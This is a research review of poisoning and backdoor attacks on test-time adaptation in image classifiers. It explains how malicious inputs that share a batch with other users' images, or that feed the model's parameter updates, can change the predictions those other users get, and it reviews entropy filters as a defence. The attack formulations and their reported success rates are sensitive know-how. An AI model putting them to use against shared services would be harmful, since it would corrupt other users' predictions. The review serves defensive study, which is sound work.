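# Defending test-time adaptation against poisoned inputs and backdoors

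## What is test-time adaptation, and how can one user's inputs change another's predictions?

Test-time adaptation (TTA) updates a trained machine-learning model during use, based on the unlabelled inputs it classifies. Engineers normally train a classifier, freeze it and deploy it. Under TTA, some of the model's internal numbers keep changing after deployment, so an image classifier trained mostly on clear-weather photographs can adjust to a week of fog without anyone labelling foggy pictures. Most TTA research concerns image classifiers.

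Test-time adaptation adjusts a model using the inputs it receives, and on a shared service some of those may come from an attacker. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) and *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small number of crafted images can spoil the predictions for other users' unmodified images. An attacker may fool a frozen classifier about the attacker's own image, but normally can't affect its predictions for anyone else's. Malicious inputs are those the attacker submits, benign inputs are those other users submit, and victim inputs are the benign inputs whose predictions the attacker wants to change.

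### Distribution shift and the corrupted-image benchmarks

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) gives everyday examples: a hospital acquires a different X-ray system, dirt settles on a factory camera, or a self-driving car enters a sandstorm. In each case, the change persists over many images, so a model can adapt to it.

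Researchers usually measure the damage with artificially corrupted photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The corruptions are types of noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, giving 75 corrupted versions of the same 50,000 images. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same method to two test sets of 10,000 small images, with 10 and 100 classes.

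Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, misclassifies 23.9% of clean ImageNet images. Schneider and colleagues found that it misclassifies 60.8% of the images in ImageNet-C.

These benchmarks measure average performance over corruptions that nobody designed to defeat a particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish this from adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change an attacker could find. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore no evidence that a model is safe against an attacker. Attack studies still use the same three datasets, mixing malicious images into batches of corrupted benign ones, because adaptation is useful on corrupted images.

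### Batch normalisation, and statistics from the test batch

Much of TTA works through one component, the batch-normalisation layer, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. An image classifier passes each image through a series of layers. A typical layer produces many channels, each a grid of numbers (activations) that record how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Batch normalisation rescales every channel separately. For an activation $z$ in channel $c$, the output is

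$$z' = \gamma_c \, \frac{z - \mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta_c .$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of the channel, together called the batch-norm statistics, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The statistics are computed by averaging over data. The scale $\gamma_c$ and the shift $\beta_c$ are parameters that the network learns by optimisation during training.

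During training, each layer computes its statistics over the current batch of images, so the output for one image depends on the others in the batch. For inference, Ioffe and Szegedy wrote, "we want the output to depend only on the input, deterministically". The standard practice is therefore to store statistics from the training data and use those fixed values for every later image.

Stored statistics become inaccurate under distribution shift. Fog, for example, changes the typical activations in a channel, so subtracting the old mean and dividing by the old standard deviation no longer gives values with a mean of zero and a variance of one. Schneider and colleagues point out that later layers depend on that property. The remedy is to discard the stored values, or give them less weight, and recompute $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ from the images being classified. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020),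 in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, observed that this adds little overhead in practice, since services already group incoming images into batches to use their hardware efficiently.

In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, replacing the statistics without changing any learned weights raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. About eight images were enough to beat the stored statistics, and the gain levelled off after 16 to 32. But networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images did not benefit, and the largest of them did slightly worse with adaptation. Nado and colleagues also report mixed results for pre-trained models, and weaker results on more natural shifts. An operator should check that adaptation helps before accepting its risks.

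### Entropy, TENT and pseudo-labels

New statistics correct the scale of the activations but ignore what the model predicts. A second group of methods uses the predictions themselves, most often through their entropy. Prediction entropy measures how spread out a model's class probabilities are. For probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ over $K$ classes it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k .$$

With natural logarithms, a confident prediction over three classes, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), has an entropy of 0.020 + 0.046 + 0.046 = 0.11. A less confident prediction, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), has an entropy of 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.361 = 1.09, close to the maximum for three classes, log 3 = 1.10. The first class has the highest probability in both. The formula doesn't use the true label, so the confident prediction has an entropy of 0.11 whether it is right or wrong.

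Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed to adapt a model by lowering this quantity. Their method, TENT, first replaces the stored batch-norm statistics with those of the current batch. It then computes the average entropy $L$ over the batch's predictions and takes one gradient step on the scale and shift parameters of every normalisation layer:

$$\gamma_c \leftarrow \gamma_c - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma_c}, \qquad \beta_c \leftarrow \beta_c - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_c},$$

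where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. (A diagram in *Tent* prints a plus sign, which would raise the entropy; Cong and colleagues give the minus sign that the method needs.) All other weights stay fixed. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and Wang and colleagues found that updating all the parameters never improved on the unadapted model.

The case for minimising entropy is empirical. Wang and colleagues found that low-entropy predictions on corrupted images are more often correct, and that heavier corruption produces higher entropy. The link is weak, with a rank correlation of only 0.22 between the change in entropy and the change in the model's true loss across the 75 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C. A model can also lower the entropy of a single prediction by putting all the probability on whichever class already leads, whether or not it is correct. TENT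 guards against this by optimising shared parameters over a whole batch, so it needs batches to work.

Error rates at the highest severity, averaged over corruption types, show how much each step contributes in Wang and colleagues' experiments:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| Test-batch statistics only | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 15.7% | 41.2% |
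| TENT | 14.3% | 37.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from test-batch statistics. On CIFAR-10-C they remove 23.5 percentage points of error, and TENT's entropy step removes another 3. A defender who stops using these statistics entirely therefore loses most of the benefit of adaptation on these benchmarks. Adaptation can also increase error without an attacker. When Wang and colleagues adapted a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

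Pseudo-labelling trains the model on its own predictions as if they were true labels. The label can be the single most probable class (a hard pseudo-label) or the full set of class probabilities (a soft one). Wang and colleagues' comparison used only predictions above a confidence threshold as labels.

Later methods mostly vary these components. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) lists many methods derived from TENT, including some that update only on low-entropy inputs. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) still describes most methods as parameter updates that either minimise entropy or reward consistent predictions.

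### Two routes from one input to another

Wu and colleagues trace the security problem to two mechanisms, the shared batch statistics and the parameter updates.

Suppose one channel has a single activation for each image, and a batch of four images gives the values 1, 2, 3 and 2. The mean is 2 and the variance 0.5, so normalisation turns the third image's value of 3 into (3 − 2)/0.71 = 1.41 (leaving out $\varepsilon$, the scale and the shift). Now suppose an attacker supplies the fourth image and raises its activation to 10. The mean rises to 4 and the variance to 12.5, so the third image's value becomes (3 − 4)/3.54 = −0.28. The third image has not changed, but its strong positive signal has become slightly negative, and the operation that usually follows normalisation sets negative values to zero. Stored statistics would have given the same result for the third image in both cases.

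Real batches are larger, so each image has less influence on the mean. In a batch of $m$ images, raising one activation by $\delta$ moves the mean by $\delta/m$. But these shifts occur in every channel of every normalisation layer, and shifts in earlier layers also change the inputs to later ones. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) gives the derivative of the loss on a victim's image with respect to the pixels of an attacker's image, which is nonzero because both images are normalised with the same mean and variance. An attacker with a copy of the model can therefore use this derivative to search for the most harmful pixels.

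This influence is immediate. Under plain test-batch normalisation, it lasts for only one batch, because the model computes new statistics for the next. Some methods keep a running average instead. Dynamic unsupervised adaptation (DUA), one of the four methods that Cong and colleagues attacked, starts from the stored statistics and adjusts them slightly with each new image, so one input can distort the statistics used for later inputs.

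Parameter updates carry over from one batch to the next by design. TENT's loss is an average over the batch, so every image, malicious or benign, contributes to the gradient that changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$. An attacker can therefore affect users who arrive after the attack has ended, and many small changes can add up. By default, TENT classifies each batch before the update takes effect, so the harm begins one batch later. If a service instead updates before predicting, as in Nguyen and Nguyen's setting, the new parameters also affect the current batch.

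Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, warn that an attacker who optimises against a particular batch of benign images may be exploiting only that batch's statistics. If so, a high success rate overstates the lasting damage to the adapted model.

If a classifier's parameters and stored statistics are frozen, one user's inputs cannot change another's predictions, because each prediction is a fixed function of a single input. Wu and colleagues leave out adaptation methods that handle each input independently for the same reason, while noting that these usually perform worse than batched ones. Processing images one at a time does not make predictions independent unless the model also returns to its original state after each image. DUA and the online version of test-time training (TTT) both process single images but carry their changes forward to the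 next one. TTT makes these changes by updating the model on an auxiliary task, such as recognising how far an image has been rotated.

### Three security problems

In the simplest case, the model starts out clean and the attacker poisons its input stream. The attacker may want to raise the error rate for all benign users or to make the model give one victim input a chosen wrong label. Su and colleagues study this on a cloud service where benign and malicious inputs share batches and users cannot inspect each other's queries. Cong and colleagues list three ways this is harder than poisoning a training set: the model usually processes each poisoned input once instead of many times, only part of the model changes, and benign inputs keep updating it in a different direction.

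A more selective attacker wants the model to misbehave only when an input contains a trigger, a pattern such as a small patch that makes the model give the attacker's label. The hidden behaviour that the trigger activates is called a backdoor. Nguyen and Nguyen induce a backdoor in a clean model through adaptation alone, while keeping predictions on other inputs close to normal. The attacker doesn't need to alter the victim's file, because the patch can be a sticker on an object that the victim photographs. However, the attack works only if malicious and victim inputs share a batch, so its effect is less durable than the word "backdoor" suggests. *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* (2024) addresses a related case, in which the attacker hides the trigger in unlabelled data that someone uses to adapt a model to a new domain.

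The third problem is a backdoor planted before deployment. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) defines this as an attack in which an adversary poisons part of the training data so that the model associates a trigger with a target label, and needs no further contact with the model after deployment. The user may have downloaded the model with the backdoor already in it. Adapting the model does not reliably remove the backdoor. *AdaptGuard* (2023) reports that it sometimes still works after the user has retrained the model on new data.

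Restoring the original weights and stored statistics undoes whatever a poisoned stream has done to a clean model, including any trigger response the stream induced. It does not remove a backdoor that was present before adaptation began, because the original weights contain it.

The word "adaptive" causes confusion throughout this literature because its meaning varies. Schneider and colleagues apply it to tests in which a model may adjust to a batch of images before predicting. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), "adaptive batch normalization" means re-estimating the statistics without retraining. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) uses "adaptive defenses" for defences that run an optimisation at test time. In *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), an "adaptive attack" is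 one designed with the defence in mind. From here on, this report uses "adaptive" only in this last sense, for an attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack against it.

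## What can an attacker do, and how much must the attacker know?

Published attacks on test-time adaptation have different goals. Wu and colleagues mainly target one victim input. Cong and colleagues and Su and colleagues try to raise the error rate for everyone. So do Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*. Nguyen and Nguyen target only inputs that contain a trigger, and argue that a rational attacker gains little concrete benefit from degrading performance in general.

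Studies of attacks on chosen inputs usually report an attack success rate, the share of targeted inputs that receive the attacker's label. The natural measure of general degradation is the benign error rate, the share of benign inputs that the model misclassifies. Su and colleagues call the benign error rate an attack success rate too, so their percentages are not comparable with those of Wu and colleagues.

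Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows its current weights, a grey-box attacker knows only the weights it started with, and a black-box attacker knows neither. White-box and grey-box attackers differ only because adaptation changes the weights during use.

| Attack | Goal | Model knowledge | Sees other users' inputs? | Needs their true labels? | Arrival of malicious inputs | Malicious share in main tests |
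|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One victim input, or general degradation | White-box | Yes | Only for general degradation and the stealthy variant | Same batch as the victims | 2.5–20% of the batch |
| Cong and colleagues | General degradation | Black-box, but knows the adaptation method | No | No | Before the test images, or mixed into the stream | All inputs during the attack; lower in mixed streams |
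| Su and colleagues | General degradation | Grey-box, plus the model's outputs on the attacker's own inputs | No | No | Batches spread through the stream, or concentrated | 50% of the stream |
| Rifat and colleagues | General degradation | White-box, with a grey-box test | Yes | No | Same batch as the victims | 20% of the batch |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | Only inputs with a trigger | Grey-box | No | No | Same batch as the victims | 50% of the batch |

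Published comparisons differ from some of these entries. Nguyen and Nguyen list the attack by Rifat and colleagues as needing no access to user data, but its algorithm computes the loss on the benign images in the batch. Su and colleagues classify the attack by Cong and colleagues as grey-box. They cite its published code as evidence that the attacker trains the substitute model on the target's own training set, whereas Cong and colleagues describe a separate set of images.

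### With the current model and the whole batch in view

Wu and colleagues named their method the Distribution Invading Attack. The attacker holds the current weights and can read, but not alter, every benign input in the batch. They suggest a malicious insider as one way to get this access. The attacker then solves a two-level optimisation problem:

$$\min_{X_{\text{mal}}} \; \ell\big(f(x_{\text{victim}};\, \theta^*(B)),\; y_{\text{target}}\big), \qquad B = X_{\text{mal}} \cup X_{\text{benign}} .$$

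Here $X_{\text{mal}}$ is the set of malicious images, $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the victim's prediction approaches the chosen label $y_{\text{target}}$, and $\theta^*(B)$ is the model after it has adapted to the whole batch $B$. The outer problem is to choose the malicious pixels, and the inner problem is to find $\theta^*(B)$, which the service does by minimising entropy or a similar loss.

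The attacker optimizes the malicious images iteratively. In each round, the attacker places them in the batch, recomputes the batch-norm statistics, simulates the parameter update and measures the loss on the victim. The attacker then changes the malicious pixels slightly in the direction that lowers this loss and clips them to the permitted range.

Simulating the parameter update takes a lot of compute and makes the gradients unreliable. Most adaptation methods take only one small step per batch, so Wu and colleagues skip the simulation and treat the learned parameters as unchanged. Only the batch-norm statistics then respond to the malicious images, which leaves a single-level optimization problem. In their tests, this shortcut worked at least as well as the full simulation, and the attacker doesn't need to know which adaptation method the service runs. But it exploits only the shared statistics,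 so its results are weak evidence about lasting damage to the parameters.

The table gives the attack success rate for one victim input in a batch of 200. Each range covers six adaptation methods, including TENT and plain test-batch normalisation, on images with medium-severity corruption.

| Malicious inputs | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 57.9–80.8% |
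| 10 | 23.2–25.9% | 26.1–46.8% | 92.8–99.5% |
| 20 | 45.7–55.5% | 71.6–93.7% | 100% |
| 40 | 82.9–92.8% | 99.9–100% | not reported |

Attacks using ten malicious images, or 5% of the batch, nearly always succeeded on ImageNet-C but succeeded only about a quarter of the time on CIFAR-10-C. Success also depended on the network. With 40 malicious inputs on CIFAR-10-C and test-batch normalisation, the success rate was 92.8% on a ResNet-26 and 79.1% on a VGG-19, an older design with fewer batch-norm layers. Wu and colleagues suspect that each additional batch-norm layer gives the attacker more to exploit.

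Degrading overall accuracy took more malicious inputs. Under test-batch normalisation, 40 malicious images raised the error rate on benign images from 10.7% to 28.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 34.5% to 58.4% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised it from 47.8% to 79.0%.

Attacking one targeted input can also cause wrong predictions on other benign inputs, which might alert the operator. Wu and colleagues therefore added a second term to the attack's loss function to favour correct labels on those other inputs. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, benign accuracy then fell by only about 2 percentage points, while the attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time.

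In most of these results, the attacker can submit any valid image, however strange it looks. When Wu and colleagues limited each pixel change to 8/255 of the full range, an almost invisible amount, the attacker needed 32 images instead of 16 for near-certain success on ImageNet-C. They also hid 20 images with optimised artificial snow among ordinary snowy ones, and this attack succeeded 64–68% of the time.

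### Without the current weights

Cong and colleagues assume an attacker with much less knowledge and control, who never sees the target's weights, architecture or outputs and cannot control when the malicious inputs arrive. The attacker does know the adaptation method and can collect images that resemble the training data.

The attacker uses those images to train a surrogate, a separate model that stands in for the target. For TENT, the attacker alters images until the surrogate's predictions have high entropy, then submits them to the real service. This is a transfer attack, which the attacker computes on one model and uses against another. In the experiments, the surrogate was a VGG-11 and the targets were ResNets.

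The best-known figure in the paper is a fall in accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83% after only 10 poisoned inputs. It does not come from the surrogate. The target was a ResNet-50 using DUA, the method that keeps running batch-norm statistics, and the test images were uncorrupted CIFAR-100 pictures. Because DUA has no loss function to attack, Cong and colleagues simply added random noise to the images. (Their introduction attributes the same drop to TTT, but the detailed results show DUA.)

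DUA's update rule explains why so few inputs suffice. After each input it sets

$$\hat{\mu}_t = (1 - m_t)\,\hat{\mu}_{t-1} + m_t\,\mu_t ,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the mean for the new input, $\hat{\mu}_t$ is the running mean and $m_t$ starts at about 0.1 and shrinks slowly. With the settings in these experiments, the first ten inputs together receive more than half the weight in the running mean. Ten noisy images can therefore displace most of what the model stored from training.

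Methods that update on batches needed far more poison. Cong and colleagues fed TENT 8,000 poisoned images in 40 batches of 200, and the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 fell by 12.5 percentage points on images with fog and 15.2 points on images with reduced contrast. TTT, which changes more of the network, was easier to damage. After 50 poisoned images, its accuracy on glass-blurred images was 30.9%, compared with 61.9% for the same model without adaptation.

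The attack's timing also affects how much damage it does. When DUA received 500 benign images and then 500 poisoned ones, accuracy under glass blur was 44.4%. In the reverse order it was 66.2%, because the benign images had repaired most of the damage. Users who query the model before it recovers still get the worse predictions.

An attacker who knows the initial weights has an advantage over one who has only a surrogate model, and keeping later updates secret protects the service very little. Rifat and colleagues repeated their attack using the initial weights instead of the current ones, and the benign error rate under test-batch normalisation on CIFAR-10-C fell only from 38.9% to 36.0%. Su and colleagues trained a local copy to imitate the target as it changed, using the class probabilities the service returned for the attacker's inputs. With this copy, their strongest attack on TENT produced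 a benign error rate of 73.9%, compared with 73.6% with the true current weights. Their method depends on those probabilities, so a service that returned only the top label would give the attacker less to copy.

### Without sight of other users' inputs

Su and colleagues argue that earlier attacks exaggerated the risk, because users of an ordinary cloud service cannot read each other's queries or the current weights. In their view, a threat model should not let the attacker poison the model before anyone else arrives, as in the main tests by Cong and colleagues, or fill the whole input stream. It should also count every query towards the attacker's budget, because a burst of queries from one user could raise an alarm. Frequent querying also poses a technical problem, because standard black-box attacks estimate gradients by querying a fixed model many times, but here each query changes the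 model.

Su and colleagues' own attack uses clean images that the attacker already has in place of the unseen benign inputs. This substitution alone worked poorly because the poisoned images produced internal features far from those of benign images, so the harm did not carry over to separate batches. The researchers therefore added a constraint that keeps the mean and covariance of each poisoned image's features close to those of its clean original. If the network processes poisoned and benign images similarly, an update that causes errors on the poisoned images should also cause errors on the benign ones.

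Adding the constraint raised the benign error rate from 20.2% to 45.2% for one version of the attack against EATA, a relative of TENT that ignores high-entropy inputs. Su and colleagues built one version that gives the poisoned images high entropy and another that gives them low entropy, because the better choice depends on whether the service filters its inputs.

The next table shows the benign error rate without an attack and under the most harmful of the seven attacks compared (five on ImageNet-C). In the attacks, poisoned batches arrived at regular intervals.

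| Adaptation method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8% | 46.2% | 82.1% |
| TENT | 19.7% → 73.9% | 60.3% → 92.1% | 63.5% → 78.0% |
| EATA | 18.0% → 45.2% | 32.2% → 47.3% | not reported |
| SAR | 18.9% → 26.8% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 61.3% → 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% → 18.3% | 32.1% → 32.8% | 63.0% → 68.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% → 19.1% | 29.1% → 32.3% | 53.4% → 59.9% |

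SAR filters inputs and seeks parameter values at which small changes do little harm. CoTTA averages its weights over time, and ROID keeps mixing the original model back in. These results support part of Su and colleagues' argument, since CoTTA and ROID lost little accuracy on the CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet-C, every attacked method still made fewer errors than a model with no adaptation. But on CIFAR-10-C, an attacker who saw no one else's data raised TENT's error from less than half the unadapted model's to far above it.

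Su and colleagues modified the Distribution Invading Attack to meet their rules, and this version raised TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C only from 19.7% to 26.0%. Their formal description combines malicious and benign inputs in one batch, but their experiments placed poisoned batches between benign ones, which removes the shared statistics that the original attack exploits. The small increase shows that the attack does little lasting damage to the parameters, but it doesn't measure the effect on users whose inputs share a batch with the attacker's.

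The "realistic" setting gives the attacker more power in two other respects. Su and colleagues let the attacker supply half of all inputs and change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its full range, whereas Rifat and colleagues allowed 20% of the batch and about a tenth of that change.

### Without true labels

Rifat and colleagues object to a different assumption, that the attacker knows the correct labels of the benign inputs. Wu and colleagues' attack needs these labels to raise the error rate for everyone, because it maximises the model's loss on those inputs. Even an insider at the service would have only the model's predictions, since a service that knew the correct labels would not need a classifier. The objection does not apply to the basic attack on a single victim, where the attacker supplies the label.

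The older attack became almost harmless when it used predicted labels instead of true ones. On CIFAR-10-C with test-batch normalisation, the benign error rate was 20.0% with no attack, 21.0% when the attack used predicted labels, and 34.1% when it used true labels. Taken alone, this result would suggest that test-time adaptation is fairly safe from attackers who don't have the true labels.

Rifat and colleagues then built an attack that needs none. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern that other researchers had observed late in training: the final-layer features of each class gather tightly around the class average, and the model in effect picks the nearest average. An image whose features move away from its class average is therefore more likely to be misclassified. For each benign image $x$, the attacker tries to increase

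$$d\big(h(x), c(x)\big) \;-\; d\big(h(x), g\big) \;+\; p(x)\, d\big(h(x), h'(x)\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance, $h(x)$ and $h'(x)$ are the image's features before and after adaptation, $c(x)$ is the average for its predicted class, $g$ is the average over the batch and $p(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class. The first term pushes images away from their class averages and the second pulls them together into one undifferentiated group. The third makes adaptation change the features as much as possible. That last term did most of the work, giving 34.3% error by itself against 38.9% for all three.

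Benign error rates across five adaptation methods, with 40 malicious images in a batch of 200, were as follows.

| Attack | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7–23.1% | 49.4–52.6% | 42.3–43.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, predicted labels | 20.7–24.2% | 51.0–53.7% | 44.8–46.3% |
| Wu and colleagues, true labels | 33.5–36.8% | 62.6–64.2% | 49.5–52.1% |
| Rifat and colleagues, no labels | 37.3–40.2% | 62.1–64.0% | 49.1–51.1% |

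The attack without labels was stronger on CIFAR-10-C and about equal on the other two datasets. Hiding the labels therefore offers little protection, and the older attack failed more because of its loss function than because of any strength in TTA. But this answers only one of the objections to the attack's realism, since the attacker still needs to see the benign images in the batch and, in the main experiments, also has the current weights.

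The attack did steadily less damage as the attacker controlled a smaller share of the batch. Under test-batch normalisation on CIFAR-10-C, the error rate was 49.8% with 80 malicious inputs, 31.2% with 20 and 25.1% with 10. Those 10 inputs made up 5% of the batch and added about 5 percentage points of error.

### Harming only inputs that contain a trigger

A general rise in errors may be noticeable even without labels, for example if one class suddenly appears too often in the predictions. Nguyen and Nguyen designed their 2026 attack to avoid this kind of detection. Its trigger is meant to work whatever else the image shows. The attacker has the initial weights but does not know the adaptation method, the later weights or anyone else's inputs.

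The attacker first practises the attack on images they already have. In each round, they randomly assign some of these images to three groups: stand-ins for victims, which carry the trigger; stand-ins for benign inputs; and malicious inputs, whose pixels can be adjusted. They adjust those pixels using two losses, one that rewards the target label on the triggered images and one that penalises any change in the predictions for the benign stand-ins. Because the groups change every round, the pixel changes have to work alongside many different images, which helps them work on images the attacker has never seen.

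The gradients of the attack loss and the stealth loss conflicted in 99.9% of steps. Adding the two losses together gave an attack success rate of 37.7% on CIFAR-10-C with one of the triggers. Nguyen and Nguyen raised this to 91.0% by keeping each step close to the direction that favours the attack and limiting how far the stealth loss could shift it.

In the main tests, the attacker controlled half of each batch of 200 inputs (per the paper's appendix), and 5% of inputs were victim inputs containing the trigger. The attack's success rates against TENT and four related methods depended on the dataset and on whether the trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole image or patches in its corners.

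| Dataset | Wave pattern | Corner patches |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 89.6–95.9% | 79.3–93.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 66.9–81.5% | 88.0–93.5% |
| ImageNet-C | 95.2–97.0% | 88.5–92.5% |

Without an attack, at most 3.6% of triggered images received the target label. The result is less uniform across networks, with success ranging from 37% to 76% when Nguyen and Nguyen replaced the ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-50. The attack kept most of its success against a median-based form of batch normalisation, but much less of it against averaged weights.

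The attack's success depends strongly on the attacker's share of each batch. Average success was about 60% when that share varied at random between 10% and 50%, but about 38% when it was close to 10% in most batches. Nguyen and Nguyen acknowledge that very low participation remains a limitation.

They measured stealth in two main ways, both on inputs without the trigger. They compared the distribution of prediction entropy with and without the attack, and they measured how much more often the model's predictions for an image and a slightly altered copy differed. Their attack changed both measures less than Rifat and colleagues' attack, which they had modified for triggers (0.23 against 0.60 on the entropy measure for CIFAR-10-C, and 21.1 against 28.1 on the disagreement measure). The overall mix of predicted labels also stayed close to normal.

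Neither measure shows whether benign predictions remain correct. A score of 21.1 is also well above ordinary adaptation's score of zero, so an operator with a trustworthy record of normal behaviour might still notice the attack.

### Which assumptions are plausible for a shared service?

The easiest assumption to justify is that the attacker knows the initial weights. Su and colleagues point out that many services build on well-known public models, which anyone can download. An operator who trains a private model faces the weaker attacker that Cong and colleagues describe, who needed thousands of images to seriously damage TENT. Access to the current weights is much less plausible without an insider, but it makes little difference because white-box and grey-box results are close.

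The assumption that an attacker can see other users' inputs is harder to justify. Wu and colleagues concede that this might be difficult, since some users keep their images secret, and suggest that an attacker could use similar pictures from the internet instead. The later attacks by Su and colleagues and by Nguyen and Nguyen show that such substitutes can work. But both attacks used images from the same benchmarks as the victims' images, and an attacker who misjudged what other users were sending would probably do worse.

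Whether an attacker can share a batch with a particular victim depends on traffic. This is hard to arrange on a busy service, but on a quiet one, a single persistent user might fill much of every batch. The malicious inputs can also come from several accounts, since Nguyen and Nguyen define the attacker's share by the role of the inputs, not by who submitted them. The operator of a busy service could process each customer's inputs in separate batches. This would stop attacks that work only through shared statistics, but not the lasting damage that Su and colleagues measured.

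The weakest assumption in the newer work is the share of the batch that the attacker controls. Controlling half the inputs is hard to reconcile with Su and colleagues' own principle that the attacker should not monopolise the service. Results for an attacker who controls 5% or 10% of the batch are more informative for a large service. At those levels, general degradation is modest on CIFAR-10-C and the trigger attack fails more than half the time, but the fully informed attack on a single ImageNet-C victim still works almost every time.

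An attacker has less need to hide changes to the images when people don't check each one. Wu and colleagues note that nobody may be monitoring test inputs, and a service that handles thousands of images an hour is unlikely to inspect them by eye. However, large pixel changes give automated checks more to detect.

A fair test of a defence would therefore give the attacker the initial weights and knowledge of the adaptation method, but not other users' inputs. It would also report results for several sizes of the attacker's share of the batch, including small ones. White-box tests are still useful as a worst case, particularly where an insider is a realistic threat.

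## Can filtering by entropy or confidence keep malicious inputs out?

Some adaptation methods already filter their inputs. EATA and SAR exclude inputs with high prediction entropy from the parameter update, and SoTTA adapts only to inputs that the model classifies with high confidence. These filters would remove malicious inputs with little extra computation if such inputs always made the model uncertain.

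Researchers designed these filters mostly for purposes other than blocking malicious inputs. Niu, Wu and colleagues built EATA in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022) to reduce computation and avoid the unreliable gradients that uncertain predictions produce. Several of the same researchers introduced SAR in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) to keep adaptation stable on difficult streams of inputs. In *SoTTA* (2023), Gong, Kim and colleagues wanted to exclude "noisy" inputs, such as photographs taken with a fallen leaf on the lens. They mention malicious users and tested one attack, but they chose the filter after observing that models are less confident about noisy inputs.

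### How the filters choose inputs

EATA gives each input $x$ a weight in the update, based on its prediction entropy $H(x)$ and the number of classes $K$:

$$S(x) = \begin{cases} e^{\,E_0 - H(x)} & \text{if } H(x) < E_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad E_0 = 0.4 \log K .$$

For three classes, the threshold $E_0$ is 0.44. The confident prediction from the background section, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), has an entropy of 0.11, so it passes with a weight of $e^{0.33}$ = 1.39. The prediction (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) has an entropy of 1.09 and gets a weight of zero. The threshold is 0.92 for ten classes and 2.76 for 1,000.

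EATA also skips redundant inputs. It keeps a running average of the predictions it has adapted to and ignores any new input whose prediction is too similar to that average. Niu and colleagues found that on ImageNet images with heavy Gaussian noise, the entropy weight alone cut the error rate from 71.6% to 65.7%, while the number of images used in updates fell from 50,000 to 26,694.

SAR also updates only on inputs below a fixed entropy threshold, treating them as reliable. But if the running average of the entropy falls too low, SAR restores the original parameters, because the model has probably collapsed.

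SoTTA filters inputs by confidence, the highest class probability, instead of entropy. It keeps an input if the confidence exceeds 0.99 on CIFAR-10-C, 0.66 on CIFAR-100-C or 0.33 on ImageNet-C. It stores these inputs in a memory of 64 images, replacing old ones with new ones to balance the predicted classes. After every 64 inputs, it adapts to the stored images.

A fixed entropy threshold can work better on one dataset than on another. *REALM* (2023) reports that many noisy CIFAR-10 images fall below EATA's threshold from the start, while most noisy ImageNet images begin above it. *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) therefore uses the current batch's mean entropy as the threshold instead.

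The table applies these rules to the two example predictions. The last row assumes that they form a batch of two.

| Rule | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| EATA: entropy below 0.44 | Kept | Dropped |
| SoTTA, CIFAR-10-C setting: confidence above 0.99 | Dropped | Dropped |
| SoTTA, ImageNet-C setting: confidence above 0.33 | Kept | Kept |
| Batch mean: entropy no higher than 0.60 | Kept | Dropped |

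Using the batch mean creates a new weakness, because an attacker who supplies part of the batch helps set the threshold. If half the inputs are malicious and have almost zero entropy, the threshold falls to about half the benign average. The filter then accepts all the malicious inputs and rejects many benign ones that would normally pass.

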